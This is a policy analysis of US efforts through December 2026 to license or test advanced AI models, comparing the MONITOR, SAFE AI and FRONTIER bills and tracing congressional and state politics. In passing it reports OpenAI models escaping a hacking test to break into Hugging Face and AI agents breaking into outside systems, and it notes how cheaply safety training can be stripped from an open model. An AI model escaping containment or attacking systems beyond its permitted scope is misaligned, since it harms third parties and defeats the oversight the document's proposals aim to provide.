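Licensing could protect large AI companies from competition. In September 2026, more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework for reviewing models. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had previewed the framework to selected technology companies but largely left out smaller and open-source developers. The coalition argued that the secrecy entrenched the biggest laboratories.

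This is good evidence against secret rules, but weaker evidence against licensing, since the framework has no license requirement. A statute with public criteria would remove that advantage. Basing the requirement on a model's hacking ability would also exempt small companies whose models posed little danger, and the tests need not be expensive. Delay would be the larger burden, because a start-up with one model may run out of money while it waits for approval, whereas Google can sell other products.

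Open-weight developers have the strongest complaint, because they could not reliably comply with a license that required safeguards users cannot remove. NTIA cites research that removed the safety training from one of Meta's Llama 2 models for less than $200. The requirement would therefore effectively ban publishing the weights of any model above the threshold. That would remove a source of competition and a tool for defenders who need to analyze sensitive data without sending it to another company.

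One argument for restricting open-weight models is that nobody can recall the weights after publication. The Decoder reports that AISI calls this "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". That justifies more caution with an American open-weight model that would be the first to offer a dangerous ability, but it is a poor reason to block one that only matches a Chinese model already available for download.

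### Leverage over speech

Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that officials who control a company's access to the market can demand other concessions. China required companies to register their algorithms in 2022, and extended registration and security assessments to public generative AI services the following year. Regulators later withheld approval until they were satisfied that models reflected "core socialist values". Loesel fears that a US agency might first require safeguards against cyberattacks and eventually ask why a model disagrees with federal policy. He prefers voluntary testing by CAISI.

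Licensing could give officials leverage to make political demands, but China is an imperfect guide to that danger because its government controlled political speech long before it registered algorithms. Keeping testing voluntary may not remove the leverage. In June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, although no law required it to. A license that covered only hacking ability, with written reasons for decisions and a quick appeal to a judge, could leave officials less room for political demands than private negotiations do. It would provide much less protection if Congress let the licensing agency add new conditions whenever it liked. First Amendment law would limit some of those conditions, but a company eager to start selling might accept them rather than sue.

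### False assurance

A license could also make people feel safer than they are. A hospital director who heard that the government approved AI models might postpone a security upgrade, even though a criminal could attack the hospital with a downloaded copy of Kimi K3. Customers might assume that a certified model was safe in every respect, when the examiner had tested only its ability to hack.

Clear wording would reduce this risk. A certificate could state which tests were run, when they were run and the limits of the result, and it could expire after a few months. Customers must now rely largely on what developers say about their own products, which can also create false confidence. An outside finding would be an improvement if people read it correctly.

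Ferren suggests using federal testing instead to create benchmarks that help customers choose AI security tools by verified performance. Buyers only need to know what a tool can find, so such a rating would not require proof that a model cannot hack.

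## Why has Congress not passed a testing or licensing law?

Members of Congress have been proposing to license or test advanced AI models since 2023, but as of early December 2026 none of their proposals had become law. The earliest proposals came before any model could hack well. By the time models could, testing had become part of a larger fight over state AI laws, and the president opposed new rules for the industry.

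### From licensing to deregulation

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models. In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a similar framework. An independent body would license developers of advanced general-purpose models, who would have to test their models before deployment. The framework was only an outline, so it gave the Senate no bill to vote on. Meanwhile, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, was holding his own forums with executives and researchers. In May 2024 his working group published a roadmap that left most AI legislation to the existing committees.

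Five senators, including Republican Mitt Romney and Democrat Jack Reed, proposed the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (S. 5616), which would have created an office in the Commerce Department to review frontier models for biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber dangers before release. The bill came closer than the other early federal proposals to an approval process for hacking ability. The group published an outline in April 2024 but did not introduce the bill until December 19. It expired when the congressional term ended 15 days later, and Romney retired. Congress had so little time to consider the bill that its failure is weak evidence of opposition.

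California got further than Congress. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, which would have applied mainly to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to test these models, keep the ability to shut them down, and withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", which included a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The bill covered attacks that a model carried out and attacks for which a model gave precise instructions, so it included some AI-assisted hacking that California's later law, SB 53, leaves out.

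California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. He argued that it targeted only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether people would use a model in risky settings. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress had also opposed the bill.

Federal policy changed direction in January 2025, when President Trump returned to office with Republican majorities in both chambers. He revoked the Biden-era order that had required developers to report their safety tests. In June, his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute to CAISI. That September, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for a federal testing program. A year later, they were still pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender,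 2026).

### State laws as a bargaining chip

Many AI companies want Congress to replace state AI laws with federal law, which is called preemption, because one national rule would be easier to follow than a different rule in each state. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, championed a version in the Senate, but senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican leaders then tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill and gave up in early December.

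On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. He directed the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court, threatened to withhold certain federal broadband money from states that had them, and directed officials to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later that month.

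The 2025 attempts to block state AI laws offered little federal regulation in return. In June 2026, House members Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a more balanced trade in a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. In exchange, large developers would have to follow federal safety rules similar to those in SB 53 and undergo outside checks twice a year.

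A document from Trahan's office said that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, and that state attorneys general would still enforce the standards. Roll Call points out that the bill does not distinguish this from preemption. States would have lost much of their power to write stricter rules. A state might still have been able to require a hacking test before release, because the draft did not restrict laws on how models are used or deployed, but a developer could have argued in court that such a test regulates development. The draft would also have ended the authority of CAISI, the federal testing body, after three years, at about the time the states regained their powers.

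Safety groups were among the draft's strongest critics. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn a minimum standard into a maximum one. His group had already run advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but also opposed preempting state laws. The technology trade group NetChoice broadly supported the draft but disliked the audits.

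The safety groups had good reason to think that states would do more than Congress. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a state framework for certifying independent AI evaluators (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But the groups' opposition also made it harder to pass one of the few bipartisan bills that would have imposed any federal safety duties.

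### The Senate talks of September 2026

Cruz was meanwhile negotiating a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. According to a Reuters report summarized in Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would let the government block the release of some models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws.

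A power to block releases would have brought the bill close to licensing, and two of the most important Republicans in the Senate helped write it. But the bill might not have covered hacking. Cruz said the talks dealt with catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, and the negotiators had not published a text.

The talks lost momentum within days. On September 10, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the bill as early as the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) described a dispute over how far the bill should go. Klobuchar wanted any agreement to make developers work with government experts to test their models. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, was not part of the negotiations, but she wanted independent testing and opposed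 preemption if the federal standard was weak. Her view mattered because Republicans had 53 seats and would normally need 60 votes to end debate on a bill.

By September 29 Cruz and Klobuchar were both saying the talks had stalled (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The committee could not vote on a bill until after the election. Cruz called this frustrating, though he had canceled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety. Cantwell published her own framework on catastrophic risks in early October (Law360, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

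### Two bills and two objections

Two senators tried to avoid the delay through unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once unless a member objects.

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, made the first attempt on September 16 with his AI Emergency Button Act, which would have required developers to build a "kill switch" into advanced models and left the companies in control of it. He had told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the midterms and probably also in the weeks after them. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected to Kennedy's bill. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul wanted Congress to understand the technology better first and feared that an open-ended rule could apply to search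 engines and medical software. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study the dangers of superintelligent AI, but Kennedy thought another study would only cause delay.

Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, tried on September 29 to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026 (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). His bill was much closer to being a testing law than Kennedy's. A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would set enforceable standards, and developers would give it access to new models at least 45 days before release.

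Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that Cruz objected to the bill because he thought it gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and that he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also said that federal standards had to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, described AI development as a race with China, and warned against legislating "hastily or in a closed manner". Since Cruz was also negotiating a bill that could let the government block releases, he seems to have disagreed with Warner mainly about who would hold that power and what would happen to state laws.

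Neither objection shows how the full Senate would have voted. Warner said he had not met a member of either party who thought Congress should do nothing, but senators who agree that Congress should act can still reject every bill proposed.

Republican leaders also had an alternative to legislation, the voluntary accord that Trump and six AI companies signed on the day Cruz blocked Warner's bill. Outside the White House, Speaker Mike Johnson praised the industry's principles and did not commit to any legislation. Two weeks earlier Trump had dismissed the issue as a "hoax", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), and had written that the government already had "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. But no federal agency has clear legal power to stop an American release.

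### Testing before release or existing law

Lawmakers returned to the subject on December 2, when the House Oversight Committee held a hearing on AI agents that had broken into outside systems. According to Johnson in CyberScoop, Morgan Plummer of Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress to make companies test their most powerful models for dangerous cyber capabilities before release, report serious incidents, and give independent evaluators enough access to check their safeguards. The proposal, as reported, would require testing but not a license, because it would not let officials block a model that did badly. Maxwell Frost, a Florida Democrat, focused on the security of the companies' own systems, which a law could improve without certifying any model.

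On the other side, Representative Eric Burlison and Neil Chilson wanted the government to make more use of existing laws. Burlison also asked how effective a regulation could be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology had changed completely by then.

Letting an agency update the tests would largely address Burlison's concern, but Cruz had objected to Warner's bill partly because he thought it gave an agency too much authority.

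### How well the usual explanations fit

The simplest explanation for Congress's inaction before 2026 is that the danger had barely appeared. In the British tests, no model took over even the weakly defended network until spring 2026. The sponsors of the 2023 and 2024 plans were asking Congress to prepare for an ability that models did not yet have.

This explanation is much weaker for September 2026, when the companies themselves were disclosing break-ins. Five months is a short time to pass a major law, but in 2024 Congress took 50 days to pass one forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. President Biden supported that law, whereas Trump opposed new restrictions on AI companies.

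Opposition to regulation and rivalry with China explain most of the deregulation of 2025, as well as Speaker Johnson's statements that companies could "self-police" and that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its lead over China. They do not explain the earlier failures, because Democrats held the Senate and the White House in 2023 and 2024, and California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047.

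Republicans were also divided. *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation* (Touchberry, 2026) describes disagreements within both parties. Hawley backed mandatory testing before release. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican from North Carolina, suggested "some sort of a certification", with industry writing the first version of the rules. Paul said he blocked Kennedy's bill because of its breadth and Congress's limited knowledge.

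Industry influence is harder to measure. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and others launched a political fund called Leading the Future, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favor light regulation. Anthropic later gave $20 million to a group that supports stronger AI rules.

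OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 before Newsom vetoed it, and Trump postponed his own executive order in May 2026 after calls from technology leaders. But the industry wanted preemption in 2025 and lost in the Senate by 98 votes. Lobbyists may find it easier to stop a bill than to pass one, because a bill can fail at many stages. By September 2026, not every company was resisting limits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and Altman agreed, Lau and colleagues report. Senator Brian Schatz doubted that this restraint would last, because companies preparing to go public have strong reasons to maximize profits.

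Competition between committees explains some details well. The bills under discussion in September would have put different departments in charge. Warner, Obernolte and Trahan chose Commerce, and Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy. Another House bill would have let Homeland Security order a model shut down. The choice of department affects which committee writes the law and supervises the agency. Warner's request would also have bypassed the committee that Cruz chairs, which may be part of what Cruz meant by a "closed manner". But these rivalries had nothing to do with Newsom's veto and cannot explain Trump's opposition.

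Congress also lacks technical staff. In 1995 it closed its Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised members on scientific questions. This shortage could help explain why the 2023 framework stayed an outline and why Paul wanted a study. It is a poor explanation for what happened to Warner's bill, because that bill would have left the technical standards to a specialist board.

By late 2026, Democrats could also rely on state laws and Republicans on voluntary agreements, and each side preferred its own option to a compromise. The bills that combined preemption with federal safety rules would have required both to give up part of what they had for a federal system that did not yet exist.

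### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both chambers on November 3. They take control on January 3, 2027, and will then have the power to issue subpoenas (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). By December 1 they had won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44 (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

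The new majorities will decide which bills get hearings and votes. Cruz will no longer control the Commerce Committee's agenda, although he or any other senator can still block a request for unanimous consent. Committees could also subpoena records of the government's voluntary testing, including the unpublished framework, though the administration might resist. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, predicts that lawmakers will examine how companies test models before release and will ask about staffing and independence at CAISI, which the administration has renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

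It is less clear that voters asked for a law on hacking ability. In an NBC exit poll, more than half said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Because the question combined the two issues, it may have counted people who were angry about a new data center but had no opinion on testing models. According to WilmerHale, the AI concerns that candidates campaigned on were job losses, electricity bills and children's safety.

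Disputes over committee jurisdiction continued after the election. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined to rule out a special House panel on AI. In November, some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea to protect their own authority. On December 1, Senate Democrats kept Schumer as their leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had supported a joint House and Senate committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

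The election could also make federal preemption of state AI laws more valuable to AI companies. Democrats now hold 30 governorships and took full control of six more state governments, so developers may face more state laws. Some companies might accept a stricter federal test in exchange for preemption, but Democrats would now give up more state power by agreeing to it.

A Senate filibuster or a presidential veto could also block any bill. The figures below hold if every member votes and all Democrats vote together.

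| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republican votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

Hawley and a few other Republicans might supply the four votes needed to end debate. Overriding a veto would be much harder, and Trump promised in September that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Democrats could attach a testing requirement to a bill he needs, such as the annual defense bill, or try to persuade him to support one. Writing his September accord into law would not be enough, because companies would still decide when to release a model.

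## What would the bills now in Congress create?

By the first week of December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three proposals, none limited to hacking, that would let the federal government block the release of a dangerous AI model. Hashim and colleagues, who compare them in the newsletter Transformer, find that each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models. The proposals differ on who runs the tests, whether a model has to meet a federal standard, and what happens if officials do nothing.

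All three bills are at an early stage. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Utah Republican, Celeste Maloy, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act on November 19 and a discussion draft on December 2, according to Targeted News Service. They are still asking for comments.

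The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, is older. Jay Obernolte introduced it on July 23 as H.R. 9925, with Lori Trahan among its five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It developed from the draft the two had published in June. On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a revised version and promised the full text later, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte has not formally joined the revision, though Trahan says they are still talking.

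Any bill that has not been enacted expires when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, which gave the MONITOR Act 31 days to become law. Even bills with committee approval have stalled: none of the 11 covered in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) had reached the House floor by September 17. Sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills in the new Congress and can change anything in them when they do.

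### A permit or a veto

The MONITOR Act would create a licensing system by requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would require models to meet government safety standards and let the commerce secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The two bills treat delay and indecision differently.

MONITOR and SAFE AI differ in what happens when a model's test results are borderline and the responsible official cannot decide. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market because nobody has approved it. Under SAFE AI, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, a model that meets the standards could go on sale unless the secretary stepped in. An understaffed regulator would therefore mainly hurt developers under MONITOR, while under SAFE AI the main risk would be to the public.

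The choice also affects who has to go to court. If MONITOR's regulator turned down a developer, the developer would have to sue for permission and probably could not sell the model in the meantime. Under SAFE AI, the government would have to issue an order and then defend it. If judges decide that releasing a model is a form of speech, both arrangements could face a First Amendment challenge, but a permit requirement would be more vulnerable to one because it applies to every covered model, including harmless ones.

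Hashim and colleagues call SAFE AI the strongest of the three bills. That is fair for the bill as a whole, which regulates more of how companies develop models. But MONITOR is stricter about whether a model with severe hacking ability could be sold without the government's agreement.

### Government evaluators inside the company

SAFE AI would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, whether to customers or internally. MONITOR and FRONTIER would instead rely on independent verification organizations, private bodies approved by the government. Schiff had been leaning toward independent monitoring for some time. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he praised putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring it.

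Evaluators inside a company would depend less on the developer's willingness to show them how to get the best performance from its model, because they could see which tools and prompts its engineers use and ask for the same ones. But the government would need enough qualified evaluators for every covered developer, and they would work beside engineers who earn far more and might later offer them jobs.

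Testing before internal deployment is a significant extension, because neither the state laws nor the voluntary federal framework requires anyone outside the company to examine a model that only the company's own staff will use.

Even so, SAFE AI might not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, because OpenAI's models escaped during a hacking test. An official running a similar test with equally weak isolation would have had the same problem. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a more direct remedy in August. He wanted to add rules on containing models to the FRONTIER Act and hoped the committee would take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

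SAFE AI would, however, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. After a break-in, a company in Hugging Face's position might not have to prove what the developer's staff intended, as it generally must under the main federal hacking statute.

The word "unintended" may not cover attacks that a person directs, which are the more ordinary case. If a criminal tells a model to attack a hospital and it does, the developer could argue that the model did what its user intended. The state laws have a similar gap.

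SAFE AI would also let CAISI, the federal testing body, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them. Neither of the other bills appears to include this power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

Such a limit on general capability could reduce cyber risk before a dangerous model exists. Hacking skill often arrives as a by-product of general improvements, so a test aimed at hacking may come too late to influence how a developer trains the model. But the limit would also slow the development of useful abilities. That would be a great deal to give up to deal with hacking alone, though the sponsors are clearly concerned about more than hacking.

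### What the FRONTIER text covers

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines catastrophic risk much as the state laws do, with the same thresholds for casualties and damage and a similar clause on unsupervised cyberattacks.

But the July text also fills much of the gap in the state laws. It covers a model that helps develop or release a "cyber weapon", even if people direct the attack, as well as one that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The state laws require "expert-level" help with the weapons they list, whereas the July text requires only that the assistance is "not publicly available". A model that wrote attack code for a gang could therefore meet the definition if the potential damage were large enough.

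The bill's 22 definitions don't include "cyber weapon" or "cyberattack." A program that encrypts a hospital's files is probably a cyber weapon, but advice on how to move through the hospital's network may not be, even though a novice criminal might need that advice just as much.

The words "not publicly available" could also weaken the rule over time. Once anyone can download an open-weight model that gives the same help, which may take only a few months, a developer could argue that the assistance is publicly available. A separate exclusion for information that people can find elsewhere prevents this argument because it does not count information from other general-purpose models, but the clause on weapons has no such wording.

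The July text also covers more incidents than the state laws do. Unauthorized access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model would count as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt, so the theft of a powerful hacking model would be reportable before the thieves had used it. State attorneys general could opt in to receive reports, which would help states that now keep separate files.

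The bill decides whom to cover by combining computing power with money. It keeps the state laws' computing threshold for a frontier model, and the main duties then depend on a company's size over the previous 36 months:

| | Revenue | Spending on AI development | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published safety framework and annual compliance audit |
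| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus assessment by an independent verification organization |

A company has to meet both tests in its row. A laboratory that spent $3 billion of investors' money and earned $40 million would not count as large, however good its model was at hacking. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte presents the link to AI spending as a way to leave smaller companies free to build. The link makes sense for limiting paperwork but less sense for limiting danger, because thieves can still steal a model from a well-funded laboratory that has no product.

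The regulator also has no power to lower the thresholds, only to raise them. The bill requires it to take account of improvements in algorithms and hardware, but for hacking those improvements are usually a reason to lower the thresholds, since smaller models keep matching larger ones from a year or two earlier. The regulator would have to ask Congress for a new law to cover a dangerous model trained with less computing power.

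Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as the least prescriptive of the three bills, with no binding federal safety standards. The July text broadly fits this description because it contains no hacking test or technical pass mark, but it does direct the regulator to write minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It also sets a general goal for the verification organizations, called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". A company meets this goal if it has reduced the risks enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh them, given how likely and how large each is.

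This is a cost-benefit test, and a model that is very good at hacking could pass it. Suppose that, with safeguards in place, a model has a 2% chance each year of contributing to an attack that costs $5 billion. The expected loss is $100 million a year. If the model brings $1 billion a year in benefits, it passes easily, even if it can take over a hardened network when someone removes its safeguards. The calculation would be harder if an attack could kill people, and the verification organization would have almost no historical data for estimating the 2%.

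A general test of this kind has an advantage over a fixed limit on hacking ability because it can give credit for defensive uses, such as finding flaws in hospital software. Each verification organization would propose its own benchmarks and methods for the regulator to approve, so two organizations might reach different conclusions about similar companies.

The July text also defines a "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a developer deploys a model that makes a new risk assessment necessary. The change could be publishing the model's weights, letting customers train it further or adding a new feature. The regulator would have 180 days to write more exact criteria.

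### The three bills compared

In the table, an asterisk marks a detail that comes from the July text of FRONTIER and may have changed in the revision. A dash marks a point that Hashim and colleagues' comparison leaves open.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | Introduced in the Senate on December 3 | House discussion draft of December 2 | H.R. 9925 introduced July 23; summary of revision published November 19 |
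| What triggers coverage | Advanced models; threshold — | Frontier models; threshold — | Training above 10^26 operations, plus revenue and AI spending* |
| Does it name cyber capability? | — | — | Yes: unsupervised cyberattacks and help with cyber weapons* |
| Who tests or assesses | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organizations |
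| Who sets the pass standard | — | The government | No binding federal safety standard |
| Who decides on release | The government must approve | The developer, if the model meets the standards and the commerce secretary does not block it | The developer, unless the government blocks it |
| Appeals | — | Sponsors promise due process | — |
| When duties begin | — | Emergency orders almost immediately; most other measures after 18 months | Rules due after 180 days; frameworks and audits after one year* |
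| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The biggest political change is in the row on state laws. The July version of FRONTIER set uniform national standards, and Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, welcomed it in a release from Obernolte's office as an alternative to a patchwork of state rules. By December, none of the three bills overrode stronger state laws. Maloy, the only Republican behind any of them, treats this as an advantage. She says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) that the bill leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards.

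Keeping state laws also denies AI companies the main thing they wanted from Congress. Developers would have to satisfy a federal regulator and still prepare for new state laws. Some companies might prefer no federal law to one on these terms.

In a September letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition of advocacy groups including Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media and Public Citizen asked senators for three minimum requirements: binding safety standards written by the government, mandatory independent evaluations, and a federal floor that left states free to go further. SAFE AI comes closest to meeting all three, although its evaluators would be independent of the companies but not of the government. The revised FRONTIER Act now includes such a floor but still has no binding standards.

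Jacobs's office promises "strong government oversight and due process" but does not describe a procedure for appeals. Congress could copy the right to go to federal court from the Senate negotiators' September draft.

### One model under three bills

Suppose the developer whose model takes over a hardened simulated network in every run without human help wants to sell access to it. The company used more than 10^26 operations to train the model. Over the past three years, it has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $600 million each year, which makes it a large developer under the state laws. Suppose also that every duty in each bill is in force, that MONITOR and SAFE AI both cover the company, and that the revised FRONTIER Act keeps the July thresholds.

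Under MONITOR, an independent verification organization would evaluate the model, and the company could not sell it until a government official received the results and approved the sale. That decision would depend on the standard. A limit on raw hacking ability would keep the model off the market, while a standard based on safeguards might allow the sale if the model refused nearly all dangerous requests.

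Under SAFE AI, government evaluators find out about the network test earlier, before the company uses the model internally. The model then has to meet the federal standards, and it fails if they include a limit on taking over hardened networks. Otherwise, the commerce secretary could still block the sale as unacceptably dangerous, but the company would have a better argument that the decision was arbitrary.

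The outcome under FRONTIER is different. The company's three-year revenue of $1.8 billion is above the $50 million threshold for a large developer and below the $5 billion threshold for a very large one. It must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it follows the framework. No verification organization has to assess it. The company could sell the model unless officials heard about the result in time and used their power to block the sale, and they would have no federal hacking standard to cite.

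If the same model came from a company with $6 billion in revenue and $12 billion in AI spending over the three years, a verification organization would have to assess how well that company managed the risk, even though the model would be no more dangerous. A size threshold is a reasonable way to decide who can afford an audit, but here it also determines whether any outside assessment takes place.

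The bills also differ in how they treat a model that can't finish an attack alone but is very useful to a human attacker. The July FRONTIER text lists help with cyber weapons as a catastrophic risk, so a framework that ignored it would be incomplete. For the other two bills to address this risk, the regulator's standards and tests would have to cover assistance. An examiner who only ran the model against a simulated network would miss most of the help it could give an attacker.

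### Would an 18-month start matter?

Hashim and colleagues say SAFE AI's main weakness is that most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law. If the bill became law on July 1, 2027, the main duties would begin on January 1, 2029.

AI hacking ability could grow substantially in those 18 months. At the AI Security Institute's estimated doubling time of 4.7 months, the length of the cyber tasks models can complete would grow about fourteenfold. At the institute's earlier, slower estimate, it would grow almost fivefold. If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind, people could download a model equivalent to the example 11 to 14 months before the duties began.

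The dates below show what would happen if the example company wanted to start selling its model three months or two years after the law passed.

| | On sale 3 months after enactment | On sale 24 months after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR | Depends on when the approval requirement starts | No sale without approval |
| SAFE AI | Sale goes ahead unless the secretary issues an emergency order | Government test and standards first; secretary can block |
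| FRONTIER, July timetable | No framework or audit required yet | Framework and annual audit, but no independent assessment at this company's size |

In the meantime, SAFE AI would let the commerce secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the bill became law. Jacobs describes this as "targeted emergency authority" for models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". A model about to go on sale might qualify if it took over a simulated hardened network in every run. The company would reply that a simulation with no defenders doesn't prove immediate danger, and that its safeguards would stop most misuse.

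For the first 18 months, then, the government would be in much the same position as it was with Anthropic's Fable in June 2026. Officials could act fast but would have no agreed standard. Their authority would be an improvement, because it would come from Congress and cover American users as well as foreigners. But the model would reach the market by default, and evaluators would not yet have a statutory right to be inside the company, so officials might again learn of a problem from a competitor.

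Some delay is unavoidable because the regulator has to hire evaluators, write standards and build tests. The July FRONTIER text gives its regulator only 180 days to write several sets of rules through ordinary rulemaking, which can easily take longer.

The sponsors could reduce the gap by starting some duties before others. Duties to give evaluators access and report test results need much less preparation than a pass standard. If those duties started within a few months, the secretary could base an emergency order on evidence from a government test, and the standards could follow when they were ready.

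### Testing mandates and shutdown orders

Several other bills would create one part of such a system. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed in September 2025, is mainly about testing. According to AGORA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), it would give the energy secretary 90 days to set up a program offering standardized and classified tests of how likely AI systems are to cause incidents.

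The program would be compulsory in practice. According to the website of ObjectSecurity, a security company, developers could not deploy a covered system without meeting the program's obligations, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. California's SB 53 allows at most $1 million per violation. On this description, a developer would have to take part in the testing but not necessarily do well, so the bill resembles a compulsory version of the current federal framework more than a license.

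The tests would cover loss of control and adversaries' use of models as weapons, so the bill addresses severe risks in general. Its choice of the Energy Department has some merit for cybersecurity because the department is used to classified work and already has the Stormbreaker testbed.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The bill would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). It would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

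This bill addresses catastrophic harm of any kind, but its shutdown order would be quite useful against a hacking agent that was out of control on a developer's own servers. Even GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed many hours to take over the hardened British range, so there might be time to stop an attack in progress if somebody noticed it. The order would be useless against a copy of an open-weight model on a criminal's computer. It would also come after release, when customers already depended on the model, which was one reason the Fable shutdown was so disruptive.

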